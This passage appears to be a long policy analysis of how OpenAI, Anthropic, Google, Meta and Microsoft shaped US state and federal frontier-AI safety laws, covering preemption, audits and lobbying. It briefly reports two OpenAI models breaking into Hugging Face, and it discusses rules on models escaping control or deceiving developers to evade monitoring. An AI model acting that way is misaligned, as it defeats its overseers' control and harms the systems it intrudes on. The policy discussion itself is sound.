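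A better explanation may be that OpenAI wants those large competitors to take on costs it already bears. After the breakout, it tightened security and expanded monitoring, and it said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If California required the same safeguards of everyone, OpenAI would be at less of a disadvantage. That would help the company commercially and could also make AI development safer.

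The timing also fits an effort by OpenAI to repair its reputation. It made its request to California publicly, within a month of the breakout, a widely reported failure. But the breakout can't explain OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits, which came more than two months earlier. The criticism of SB 3444 may explain that better. Transformer suggested that Lehane might simply have been "reading the room", or that the company had come to take the dangers more seriously.

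OpenAI gives safety as its main reason. Lehane wrote in September that companies' voluntary commitments were no longer enough, and that governments should be able to decide when AI development slows or stops. The company's support for stricter rules did increase as its models became more dangerous, as one would expect if it was sincere about safety or if it thought stricter rules were coming anyway. If OpenAI had to choose between a strict federal bill with a real chance of passing and a weaker one that also overrode state laws, its choice would help show which explanation is right.

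### How the record fits the five tests

OpenAI probably meets the first test, which is whether it shaped the state laws. Lehane takes credit for influencing both governors, and Politico reports substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists. But the evidence is weaker than in Virginia, where the privacy law's sponsor said Amazon wrote the first draft. In Illinois, Schweikert names Anthropic, but not OpenAI, among those who asked for changes to SB 315. The bill that OpenAI most clearly initiated, SB 3444, failed.

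New York provides the best evidence for the second test. The amended RAISE Act was much less strict than the bill legislators had passed, and Calvin says OpenAI pushed for the change. SB 315 is evidence against it, since it was stricter than both laws it copied.

The third and fourth tests are easier to judge because OpenAI has described its plan publicly. It supported the shared framework in Illinois, backed audits in Massachusetts and asked other states to follow. It then told Congress that the three laws showed a "meaningful consensus". The law firm Crowell & Moring agreed that the three states had created "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But, as with the privacy laws, the industry had helped create the consensus it cited.

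OpenAI's support for audits and its request to strengthen SB 53 are evidence against a defensive strategy, because both would add duties to the original template. The support for audits is stronger evidence because OpenAI endorsed them before the legislature voted, when it could have asked for the lighter New York text, and included them in its federal proposal. Its support for the California bills in September is weaker evidence, because most of them placed little burden on it and all had already passed.

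The June blueprint meets the fifth test, since it would stop states from adding their own rules on frontier risks. OpenAI proposes a stricter ceiling than the privacy industry wanted, with annual audits and federal testing, so it may care more about having one set of rules than light ones. The September post doesn't repeat the request for preemption, but it directs Congress to the blueprint. OpenAI didn't offer to accept a federal floor in either document.

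## What Anthropic, Google and Meta have backed

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that any federal AI law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill in which Anthropic proposed a federal ceiling on state rules. Google, Meta and Microsoft have done far less than Anthropic to support state laws on frontier AI, although Google and Meta have spent heavily on state elections.

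### Anthropic and the state laws

In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. In its letter, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, the company proposed "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The state would hold companies responsible for "causing actual catastrophes" instead of deciding in advance what precautions they should take.

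Anthropic favored deterrence because, it said, developers were still working out which precautions were best. But deterrence works least well for the disasters the bill covered. A company worth $50 billion has no more to lose from $500 billion of damage than from $50 billion, and a court can't compensate people who have died. Legislators narrowed the state's power to seek penalties before anyone was hurt. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the amended bill.

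Amodei also opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. In a June 2025 New York Times essay, he urged Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He sympathised with companies that wanted simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", as quoted in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. But TechNet, a trade group to which Anthropic belonged, had suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place.

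That September, while SB 53 was before California's legislature, Anthropic endorsed it, though it would have preferred a federal standard. The company said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and it approved of the exemptions for start-ups. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic and made it harder for rivals to drop those practices under competitive pressure.

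Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. After legislators passed the strict version in June 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that some key definitions were too broad or unclear. He also worried that a company might not get a chance to correct a deficient safety plan. This was close to asking for the right to cure that most state privacy laws include.

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, nevertheless credits Anthropic with helping to pass the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. It doesn't distinguish the version of the RAISE Act that Clark criticised from the much lighter one that Governor Hochul agreed to sign.

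In Illinois, Anthropic supported SB 315, which includes yearly audits, and opposed the liability shield in SB 3444. That opposition was consistent with its 2024 letter. A shield defeats the purpose of liability if liability is supposed to deter companies from causing catastrophes.

By June 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about acting before harm occurs. He wrote that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were unclear, but "now the risks are clearly here". He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

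Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's framework would keep existing state rules in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company was preparing that month to sell shares to the public and was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, while Congress was negotiating a deal that would trade preemption of state AI laws for online safety rules.

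### The draft federal bill

Anthropic then turned its framework into legislative text and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

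To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

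This bar was high. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which was serious but killed nobody and was not a billion-dollar disaster. To stop OpenAI from using the models, Commerce would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen. Much of its evidence would probably have come from an evaluator OpenAI had chosen.

The draft would have overridden state requirements for public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would have preserved state laws on child safety and civil rights, whistleblower laws, and state common law on liability. But it would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and federal agencies other than Commerce from suspending one for any reason.

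### The critics' case

Hashim, writing for Transformer, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. He objected that its evaluators are self-certified, that it makes blocking a model difficult, and that it combines both with preemption.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. A developer could choose between an auditor that wanted three months with its models and one that wanted a week, and either would satisfy the law. Illinois doesn't license auditors either, but its legislature can still require licenses. Under Anthropic's draft, Illinois might have lost that power, and Commerce could not have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an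 institute that works on AI auditing, said that a law displacing many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time".

Nathan Calvin of Encode said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. A judge would presumably consider that second harm anyway, since it would be the reason for the government's petition, but a one-sided list could still influence a close case. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model. He has a point, because the draft would have closed off the state courts and required federal courts to apply a demanding test.

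Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules for protecting models from theft, and in how it dealt with models that escape containment and with AI that automates AI research. The draft also included a power to block a model, which OpenAI's June blueprint lacked, though that power would be hard to use.

Anthropic had a particular reason to want a court involved. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) recounts how the Trump administration used export controls earlier in 2026 to force the company to withdraw its Fable 5 model. Anthropic said afterwards that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent process. Hashim thought the draft came from a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and trying to protect itself. The draft would have protected Anthropic from much of the federal government as well as from the states.

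### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days. The fullest account of his response is in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft expressed ideas the company had promoted for months and did not include everything it wanted. He wrote that preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that the draft's wording was "not precise enough".

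Cimino promised a revision making it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. With those changes, Illinois could license the auditors its law requires, and California could try again to pass the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. But he still wanted common federal standards for disclosure and incident reporting, the two areas where states had done the most. He said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit other regulation, and that Anthropic therefore had to address their concerns.

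Cimino conceded less on blocking models. He compared the court procedure to emergency orders against unsafe workplaces, and argued that a power this large needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that in a workplace emergency the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that some AI accidents may be impossible to undo. He wanted officials to be able to stop a model before having to argue the case.

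The balance of potential harm favours Mowshowitz's position, because wrongly blocking a model costs its developer some weeks of revenue, while wrongly permitting one might kill many people. But an official who can stop a company's main product overnight can also threaten to do so, and the company may give in without going to court. A temporary order that lapses unless a judge quickly confirms it would address much of both concerns.

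Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If so, it might not prevent another withdrawal like Fable 5's. He said Anthropic had taken the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

In late October, the news service Punchbowl reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing their own AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays the report, Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions. If the unnamed sources are right, the limits on Commerce in the leaked draft were deliberate.

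### From a ceiling to a floor

Amodei's essay of November 30 went well beyond the draft. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its proposals:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies, or testers licensed by them, would examine each model.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
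- A "speed limit" would slow the use of new models to build still better ones.
- Legislation would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

In response to Bullock, the essay proposed requiring private testers to hold licences. It also proposed letting the government block a model's training as well as its release, through "a well-defined administrative process". An agency could apparently make that decision without first winning in court.

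According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should primarily set a floor for state law. He also intended his principles for state legislatures, and said that complying with regulations should not protect companies from liability.

A week later, replying to a critic on X, Amodei defended Anthropic's record but admitted mistakes over the draft. He said the company should not have presented it as something resembling a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report that includes a translation of the post. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he said he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its task after congressional offices asked for legislative language.

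That may explain how the draft got out, but it doesn't explain its content very well. A clause telling a federal court to give no deference to an agency is a deliberate choice. Cimino had also publicly defended the court procedure, while promising to keep discussing how high the standard should be.

Anthropic offered a floor after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Once they take control in January 2027, a bill that replaces strong state laws with a weaker federal one will be much harder to pass. By late November, Anthropic was therefore giving up a ceiling it was less likely to get. President Trump could also veto a strict federal law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted on AI.

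But Anthropic could have just dropped its request for preemption. Amodei also asked for the government to have the power to stop his own company from training a model, which suggests that Anthropic was doing more than adjusting to the new Congress. On December 7, he also promised that Anthropic would support state and federal bills that fit his principles, or seek changes to them. What Anthropic does in 2027 will be a better guide to its motives than the essay, especially if Congress is considering both a weak bill that blocks stricter state laws and a strict bill that doesn't.

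### Google, Meta and Microsoft

In early 2025, companies sent the White House their suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Google asked for preemption and a "unified national framework" for frontier models, centred on national security. Meta wanted Congress to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda". Read literally, its proposal would have preempted strict state laws but not lenient ones. Amazon complained of a growing patchwork of state laws but did not explicitly ask for preemption. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption.

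At least one of these submissions, Google's, asked for a federal framework, which the moratorium the House passed did not provide. But the Financial Times reported that a lobbyist for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the moratorium, according to Obsolete. American Edge, which has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told Punchbowl that it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the moratorium.

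An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that the large companies all wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it themselves would look greedy. An anonymous consultant to the moratorium's opponents said that companies facing AI bills in several states originally hoped only that legislators would hesitate to pass laws Congress might soon override. If that was the aim, it failed in New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act while the Senate was still considering the moratorium.

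The table compares the companies' positions up to the passage of SB 53.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Did not formally oppose, but preferred a national law |
| Preemption in its submission to the White House, 2025 | Not mentioned | Requested | Requested | Requested | Not mentioned |
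| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Opposed | Supported "the goal" of a national approach | Lobbyist reportedly pushed for it | Lobbyist reportedly pushed for it; a group it funds advertised for it | Lobbyist reportedly pushed for it |
| Endorsed SB 53 before it passed | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Microsoft's record is the most surprising, given its part in the Washington privacy bill. On frontier AI, it had a milder reputation than most of its rivals and did not belong to TechNet, but it did not try to repeat its success with privacy by promoting its own state law.

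Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, complained in 2024 that the companies telling states to wait for a federal law were the same ones making such a law impossible. That is too sweeping for the whole industry, since Google and Meta at least told the White House what they wanted. But a company that supports a moratorium with no federal rules attached can hardly say that its main concern is a national standard.

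### Money in elections

AI companies and their executives also try to influence who writes the laws. The largest industry effort has been Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (PACs), which raise money to support or oppose candidates. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million by July 2026, roughly a third of the network's funding, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, which investigates corporate influence on government.

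OpenAI said in June that it did not direct Leading the Future or know about its operations. The Revolving Door Project thinks this contradicts a Wall Street Journal report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. Both could be true, since someone can help start a group without running it. But voters can reasonably ask how separate OpenAI is from a group that its president funds and Lehane helped conceive.

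The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator and lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in 2026 on an AI safety platform. In May, Politico put the network's spending against him at well over $1 million. By the Democratic primary in June, that spending had passed $8 million. Bores won 35 percent of the vote and lost to Micah Lasher by just over 4,000 votes.

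The margin was small enough that the money might have decided the race, but Lasher also had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the district's long-serving congressman, and there is no way to know how the vote would have gone without the advertisements. The spending may matter more for its effect on other state legislators, who could conclude that backing a strict AI bill would draw similar spending against them. Leading the Future's Democratic arm had spent a little over $15 million across ten House races by July, more than half of it on this one.

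The network's Republican arm had spent more than $8 million on 18 House and Senate races by then. Meta and Google funded separate groups that focused on California. By May 2026, those groups had spent $10.7 million on ten state legislative races, according to Politico. Both companies have many interests in Sacramento, including privacy and children's use of social media, so the total can't be read as spending against AI safety laws alone.

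Anthropic has funded the other side, announcing in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation was smaller than the Brockmans', but it came from the company itself. The donation is also fairly good evidence that Anthropic wants more regulation, since a company that only wanted to look responsible could have endorsed a bill without spending anything. A sceptic could reply that candidates elected with Anthropic's help may listen to its views on what the regulation should contain.

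Election spending also affects whether the defensive strategy saves a company money. In the worked example, backing a light law saved money only if the strict one had more than a 28 percent chance of passing. A campaign that frightens legislators away from strict bills lowers that chance, and if the chance falls below 28 percent, the company no longer has a financial reason to back even the light law. The industry can therefore back light laws where strict ones are likely and spend on campaigns elsewhere to make strict ones less likely. Lehane's endorsements and Brockman's donations may serve the same purpose even if nobody coordinates them.

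### Applying the tests

Anthropic probably meets the first test, whether a company shaped the state laws, but only in the weak sense that it asked for changes to bills in California, New York and Illinois. The law it supported in New York was less strict than the alternative under consideration, but this was not true in Illinois, where it backed audits that no other state required. Anthropic also endorsed the shared template in several states, though it never described a plan like OpenAI's to make state laws match.

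The October draft meets the last two tests. Cimino said its risk thresholds came directly from California law, and the draft would have stopped states from adding to federal rules on the most important subjects. So for a time Anthropic was doing much of what the privacy lobbyists had done, and its proposed federal replacement would have been hard to strengthen.

Anthropic has generally asked for stricter laws than its rivals have, as its defenders can point out. But the second test doesn't depend on what other companies wanted, and a strict law can be cheap for the company that supports it. Suppose outside audits would cost most developers four times what they would cost Anthropic, because Anthropic already does most of the work they require. Anthropic could then back the audits, gain an advantage over its rivals and still want a federal ceiling to protect it from further state requirements.

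Several of Amodei's November proposals are close to what Anthropic already does. For example, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model before letting the model do research on improving future ones, so a legal waiting period of that length would mainly burden its competitors. The power to block training fits the defensive strategy least, because no company can know in advance that it will find compliance easier than its competitors do. If Anthropic supports a bill that contains this power and leaves the states free to act, the October draft will look like a mistake. If it again accepts a ceiling on state laws, and gets less in return, the draft will look more like its real position.

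Google and Microsoft fail most of the tests on frontier AI. They did not promote a light state law as a model, and Google's request for preemption shows only that it wanted a single set of rules or fewer rules. Meta's position is much the same, although its campaign for app store age-check laws shows that it knows how to use the full strategy. Meta would have to do the work of complying with a frontier AI law, whereas the app store laws leave most of the work to its rivals.

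## How federal AI bills treat the state laws

In mid-2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules. Two House members later wrote bills that would have made many of the states' own rules national and stopped the states from adding to them. By December 2026 the main AI safety bills in Congress would have created federal duties and left stronger state laws in place. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

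### Blocking state laws without replacing them

The moratorium, part of a large budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It would still have allowed laws "facilitating" AI, such as laws that remove obstacles for AI companies. Supporters shortened the ban from ten years to five before the Senate struck it from the bill in July 2025.

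No state had enacted a frontier safety law by then. The RAISE Act and SB 53 were still unsigned, and the moratorium would have made them unenforceable from the day they took effect.

Republicans tried again that autumn. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were offering colleagues bill language that would stop states from enforcing AI laws. They hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, which few members like to vote against, but this attempt also failed.

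On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to recommend a federal law that would override state laws in conflict with his administration's AI policy, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026). The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. A president can't override state law just by signing an order, so this one depended on persuading Congress and pressuring the states.

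Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later despite the pressure. Pressure may have worked in Utah, where a frontier AI bill that Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed in 2026 died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter against it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator.

### The Great American AI Act

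On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. According to Bullock, Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support such a bill. By then two states had frontier safety laws, and Illinois's bill was waiting for the governor's signature.

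The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have barred any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before it makes a model available, including training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone, common-law remedies, and rules about what happens once a model is in use. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

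In return, Congress would have adopted most of what the states required. Bullock notes that parts of the draft repeat SB 53 almost word for word. The draft would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model. It would have given frontier developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as California does, rather than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow.

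The drafters changed some of these rules. They made the theft of a model reportable even if nobody was hurt, which none of the three state laws does. But they left out California's duty to report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and New York's requirement to file information on who owns a company.

The draft's audit requirements went well beyond Illinois's. Large developers would have needed an audit from an organisation licensed by CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, within a year of enactment and every six months after that. These auditors would also have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate, while auditors in Illinois mainly check whether the company followed its own framework.

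The draft set a lenient standard, though, because it treated precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model would seem to pass, even if a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. A duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, would probably have required that safeguard. CAISI might have required more in its regulations, but it would have started from the draft's definition.

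The draft would also have displaced state law outside its preemption clause, by making licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The only exception was for cases where someone died or suffered serious injury and the victims had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An auditor who carelessly missed an obvious danger would not have been liable to the victims under any state's negligence law. The threat of losing a licence would have replaced the threat of a negligence lawsuit, and its strength would have depended on how closely CAISI monitored auditors.

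The audit section and the preemption clause would both have expired after three years. Since the first audits weren't due for a year, developers would have been subject to them for about two years. States would then have regained their powers, and Illinois could presumably have enforced its own audit requirement again. But if Congress had passed the draft in 2026, the first federal audits would have been due in 2027, before Illinois's audits begin.

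### Which state laws the draft would have reached

The phrase "specifically regulating" has no history in federal preemption law, so nobody could be sure how courts would read it. Bullock considers it narrower than "relating to" but broader than the federal spam law's "expressly regulates", a test that depends only on the state law's text.

He expects courts would have looked at a law's effect. In the 2012 slaughterhouse case, California banned the sale of certain meat, and the Supreme Court treated the ban as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. If states could avoid preemption by rewording their laws, the clause would have done very little.

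On that reading, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. These include a Texas law against developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, a California law on disclosing training data, and Colorado's replacement for its algorithmic bias law. The draft's frontier safety rules included no substitute for these laws.

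State rules on chatbots and children were harder to classify. A state might, for example, forbid companies to offer children a chatbot that describes methods of suicide. Because the rule covers offering a product, it seems to fall under the exemption for models already in use. But a company might argue that it can comply only by retraining the model, so the rule in effect regulates development. The state would answer that the company could filter the chatbot's output or keep children off the service. The rule's survival could depend on whether a filter works well enough.

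A requirement to check users' ages or show a crisis line number would be much safer from preemption, because a company can do either without changing the model. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly distinguishes rules on how companies offer chatbots from rules that require them to change how they train or test the chatbots.

### The dispute over the draft

Bullock called the draft's safety rules the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought passing the draft unchanged would do more harm than good.

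He credits Anton Leicht, who also writes on AI policy, with a central argument in its favour, that the federal government needs to build up its ability to regulate AI. AI may need serious regulation within ten years and possibly within two. Only the federal government has the money, staff and national security role to do that, and it can't acquire the expertise in a few months. On this view, federal rules copied from SB 53 would improve safety even if companies' duties stayed the same, because an agency would have to hire people to enforce them. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

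The draft would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for the frameworks that companies publish. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in brief and general terms, and the state can't demand more under that law.

The administration might not have used the legal powers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, as Bullock acknowledges. Bullock still thought the powers were worth having, because a later scare might make the administration want to use them.

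Bullock weighed all this against the laws that states had not written yet. He expected AI to become more dangerous and the dangers harder to deny, so that by 2027 or 2028 states would pass laws that had been unrealistic in 2026. The draft would have blocked those laws during those years. Because states pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, he feared that the country would be stuck with its 2026 rules long after they stopped being enough.

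The three-year limit only partly addresses the concern about preemption. Congress made the credit reporting law's temporary preemption clause permanent, and AI companies would have lobbied Congress to do the same for theirs.

Leicht's point about capacity is a good reason for a federal law, but not for preemption. Congress could fund CAISI, license auditors and write regulations while letting states require more. But Obernolte wanted preemption, and a bill needed Republican votes, so Trahan had to decide whether to give up three years of state lawmaking in exchange for a federal regulator. Bullock thought the trade would have been fair if the clause had preempted only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, the subjects on which the draft created federal duties. He predicted that most AI safety groups and many child safety advocates would then have dropped their opposition.

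Few others were satisfied with the draft either. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. According to a newsletter from the law firm Hooper Lundy, House Democrats mainly disliked the preemption clause, and House Republicans worried about innovation. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

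State legislators objected because the draft would have stopped Illinois from enforcing the first audit requirement, which it had just passed, and every other state from improving on it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the draft as reigniting the fight between the states and the Trump administration.

### The FRONTIER Act

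Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier safety part of the draft and introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reported that Obernolte and Trahan had responded to critics who thought the first clause was too broad.

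The new clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. States may still enforce laws that don't target developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own agencies. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is meant to displace.

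This was close to what Bullock had asked for. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, he called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave its statement a less enthusiastic title, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

But the July bill's preemption clause had no expiry date. The June draft would have preempted state laws on a broad subject for three years, whereas the July bill's narrower preemption would have lasted until Congress changed it. Bullock's worry about being stuck with the rules of 2026 therefore applies more strongly to the July bill.

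All three states' laws left their mark on the duties in the bill. The table shows which state enacted each rule first.

| Duty in the FRONTIER Act | First enacted in |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California |
| Summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months | California |
| Report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls | California |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | New York |
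| File a statement of ownership and pay towards the cost of oversight | New York |
| Hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance | Illinois |

The audit section closely follows the one in the Illinois law, including the restrictions on note-taking and the 30-day deadline for publishing a summary. It also repeats the wording on senior personnel that the Illinois law shares with SB 1047. The federal text appeared less than three weeks after Illinois enacted its law.

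The bill goes further than any state law in several ways. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions are adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored a duty for a month could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. State attorneys general could also sue for these fines.

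The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days and would not need a court's approval, unlike the procedure Anthropic proposed that October. The secretary could then issue renewable orders of 90 days each. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. This would make it harder for an administration to force another withdrawal like that of Anthropic's Fable 5.

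### What the narrower clause leaves open

The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, California can't enforce SB 53 where it differs from the bill. If it means obligations that a state adopts after the bill passes, the three existing laws survive intact. The sponsors plainly intended the first meaning, because they named those laws as targets in their summary, but a court would start with the text of the bill.

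The clause also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It would stop states from imposing these duties on any AI developer, but the federal duty to publish a framework would apply only to frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. For example, SB 53 requires a framework from a company that has trained a frontier model, earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI over three years. The FRONTIER Act would not require one from that company, and would stop California from requiring it.

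Conversely, a company that has spent $2 billion but earned only $100 million over three years would need a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53. The sponsors were right to look at spending, since a model's danger has little to do with its sales. But they could have closed this gap without opening the other by applying the clause only to companies that the federal duties cover.

The gap could widen because the bill lets Commerce raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally capable models with less computing power, and those models could fall below the federal threshold. Commerce could not lower the threshold to cover them, and the bill would bar states from requiring disclosures about them.

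The bill also leaves a timing gap. It gives developers a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but sets no later effective date for the preemption clause. California's law has required frameworks since January 2026. If the federal bill displaced that law on enactment, developers could go a year with no legal duty to publish a framework. Most would probably keep their frameworks online, but they could weaken them without having to explain why. Delaying the preemption clause by a year would close the gap.

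The clause leaves states more power than the June draft did in one respect. It doesn't mention bans on releasing dangerous models, the central rule in SB 1047 and in the first version of the RAISE Act. The June draft treated deciding whether a model was safe to release as part of development, so it would have preempted such a ban. Under the July bill, a state could not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but it could apparently forbid unreasonably dangerous releases and sue afterwards.

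Companies would dispute that reading. One of the exemptions protects state rules on using AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over a model's release, and a company could argue that Congress therefore wanted to keep states out of release decisions. It could also argue that a state ban interferes with the commerce secretary's power to suspend models. But the clause lists only three prohibited subjects, and release isn't one of them. Leaving a subject out of an exemption is weaker evidence that Congress meant to preempt it than listing it as prohibited would be. Whistleblower protections aren't on the list either, so those in California and Illinois would survive.

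Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the bill, said it would provide clear standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Three states had frontier safety laws at the time, and those laws shared most of their wording. Developers therefore faced far fewer than fifty sets of rules, although Peters could fairly say that more were coming.

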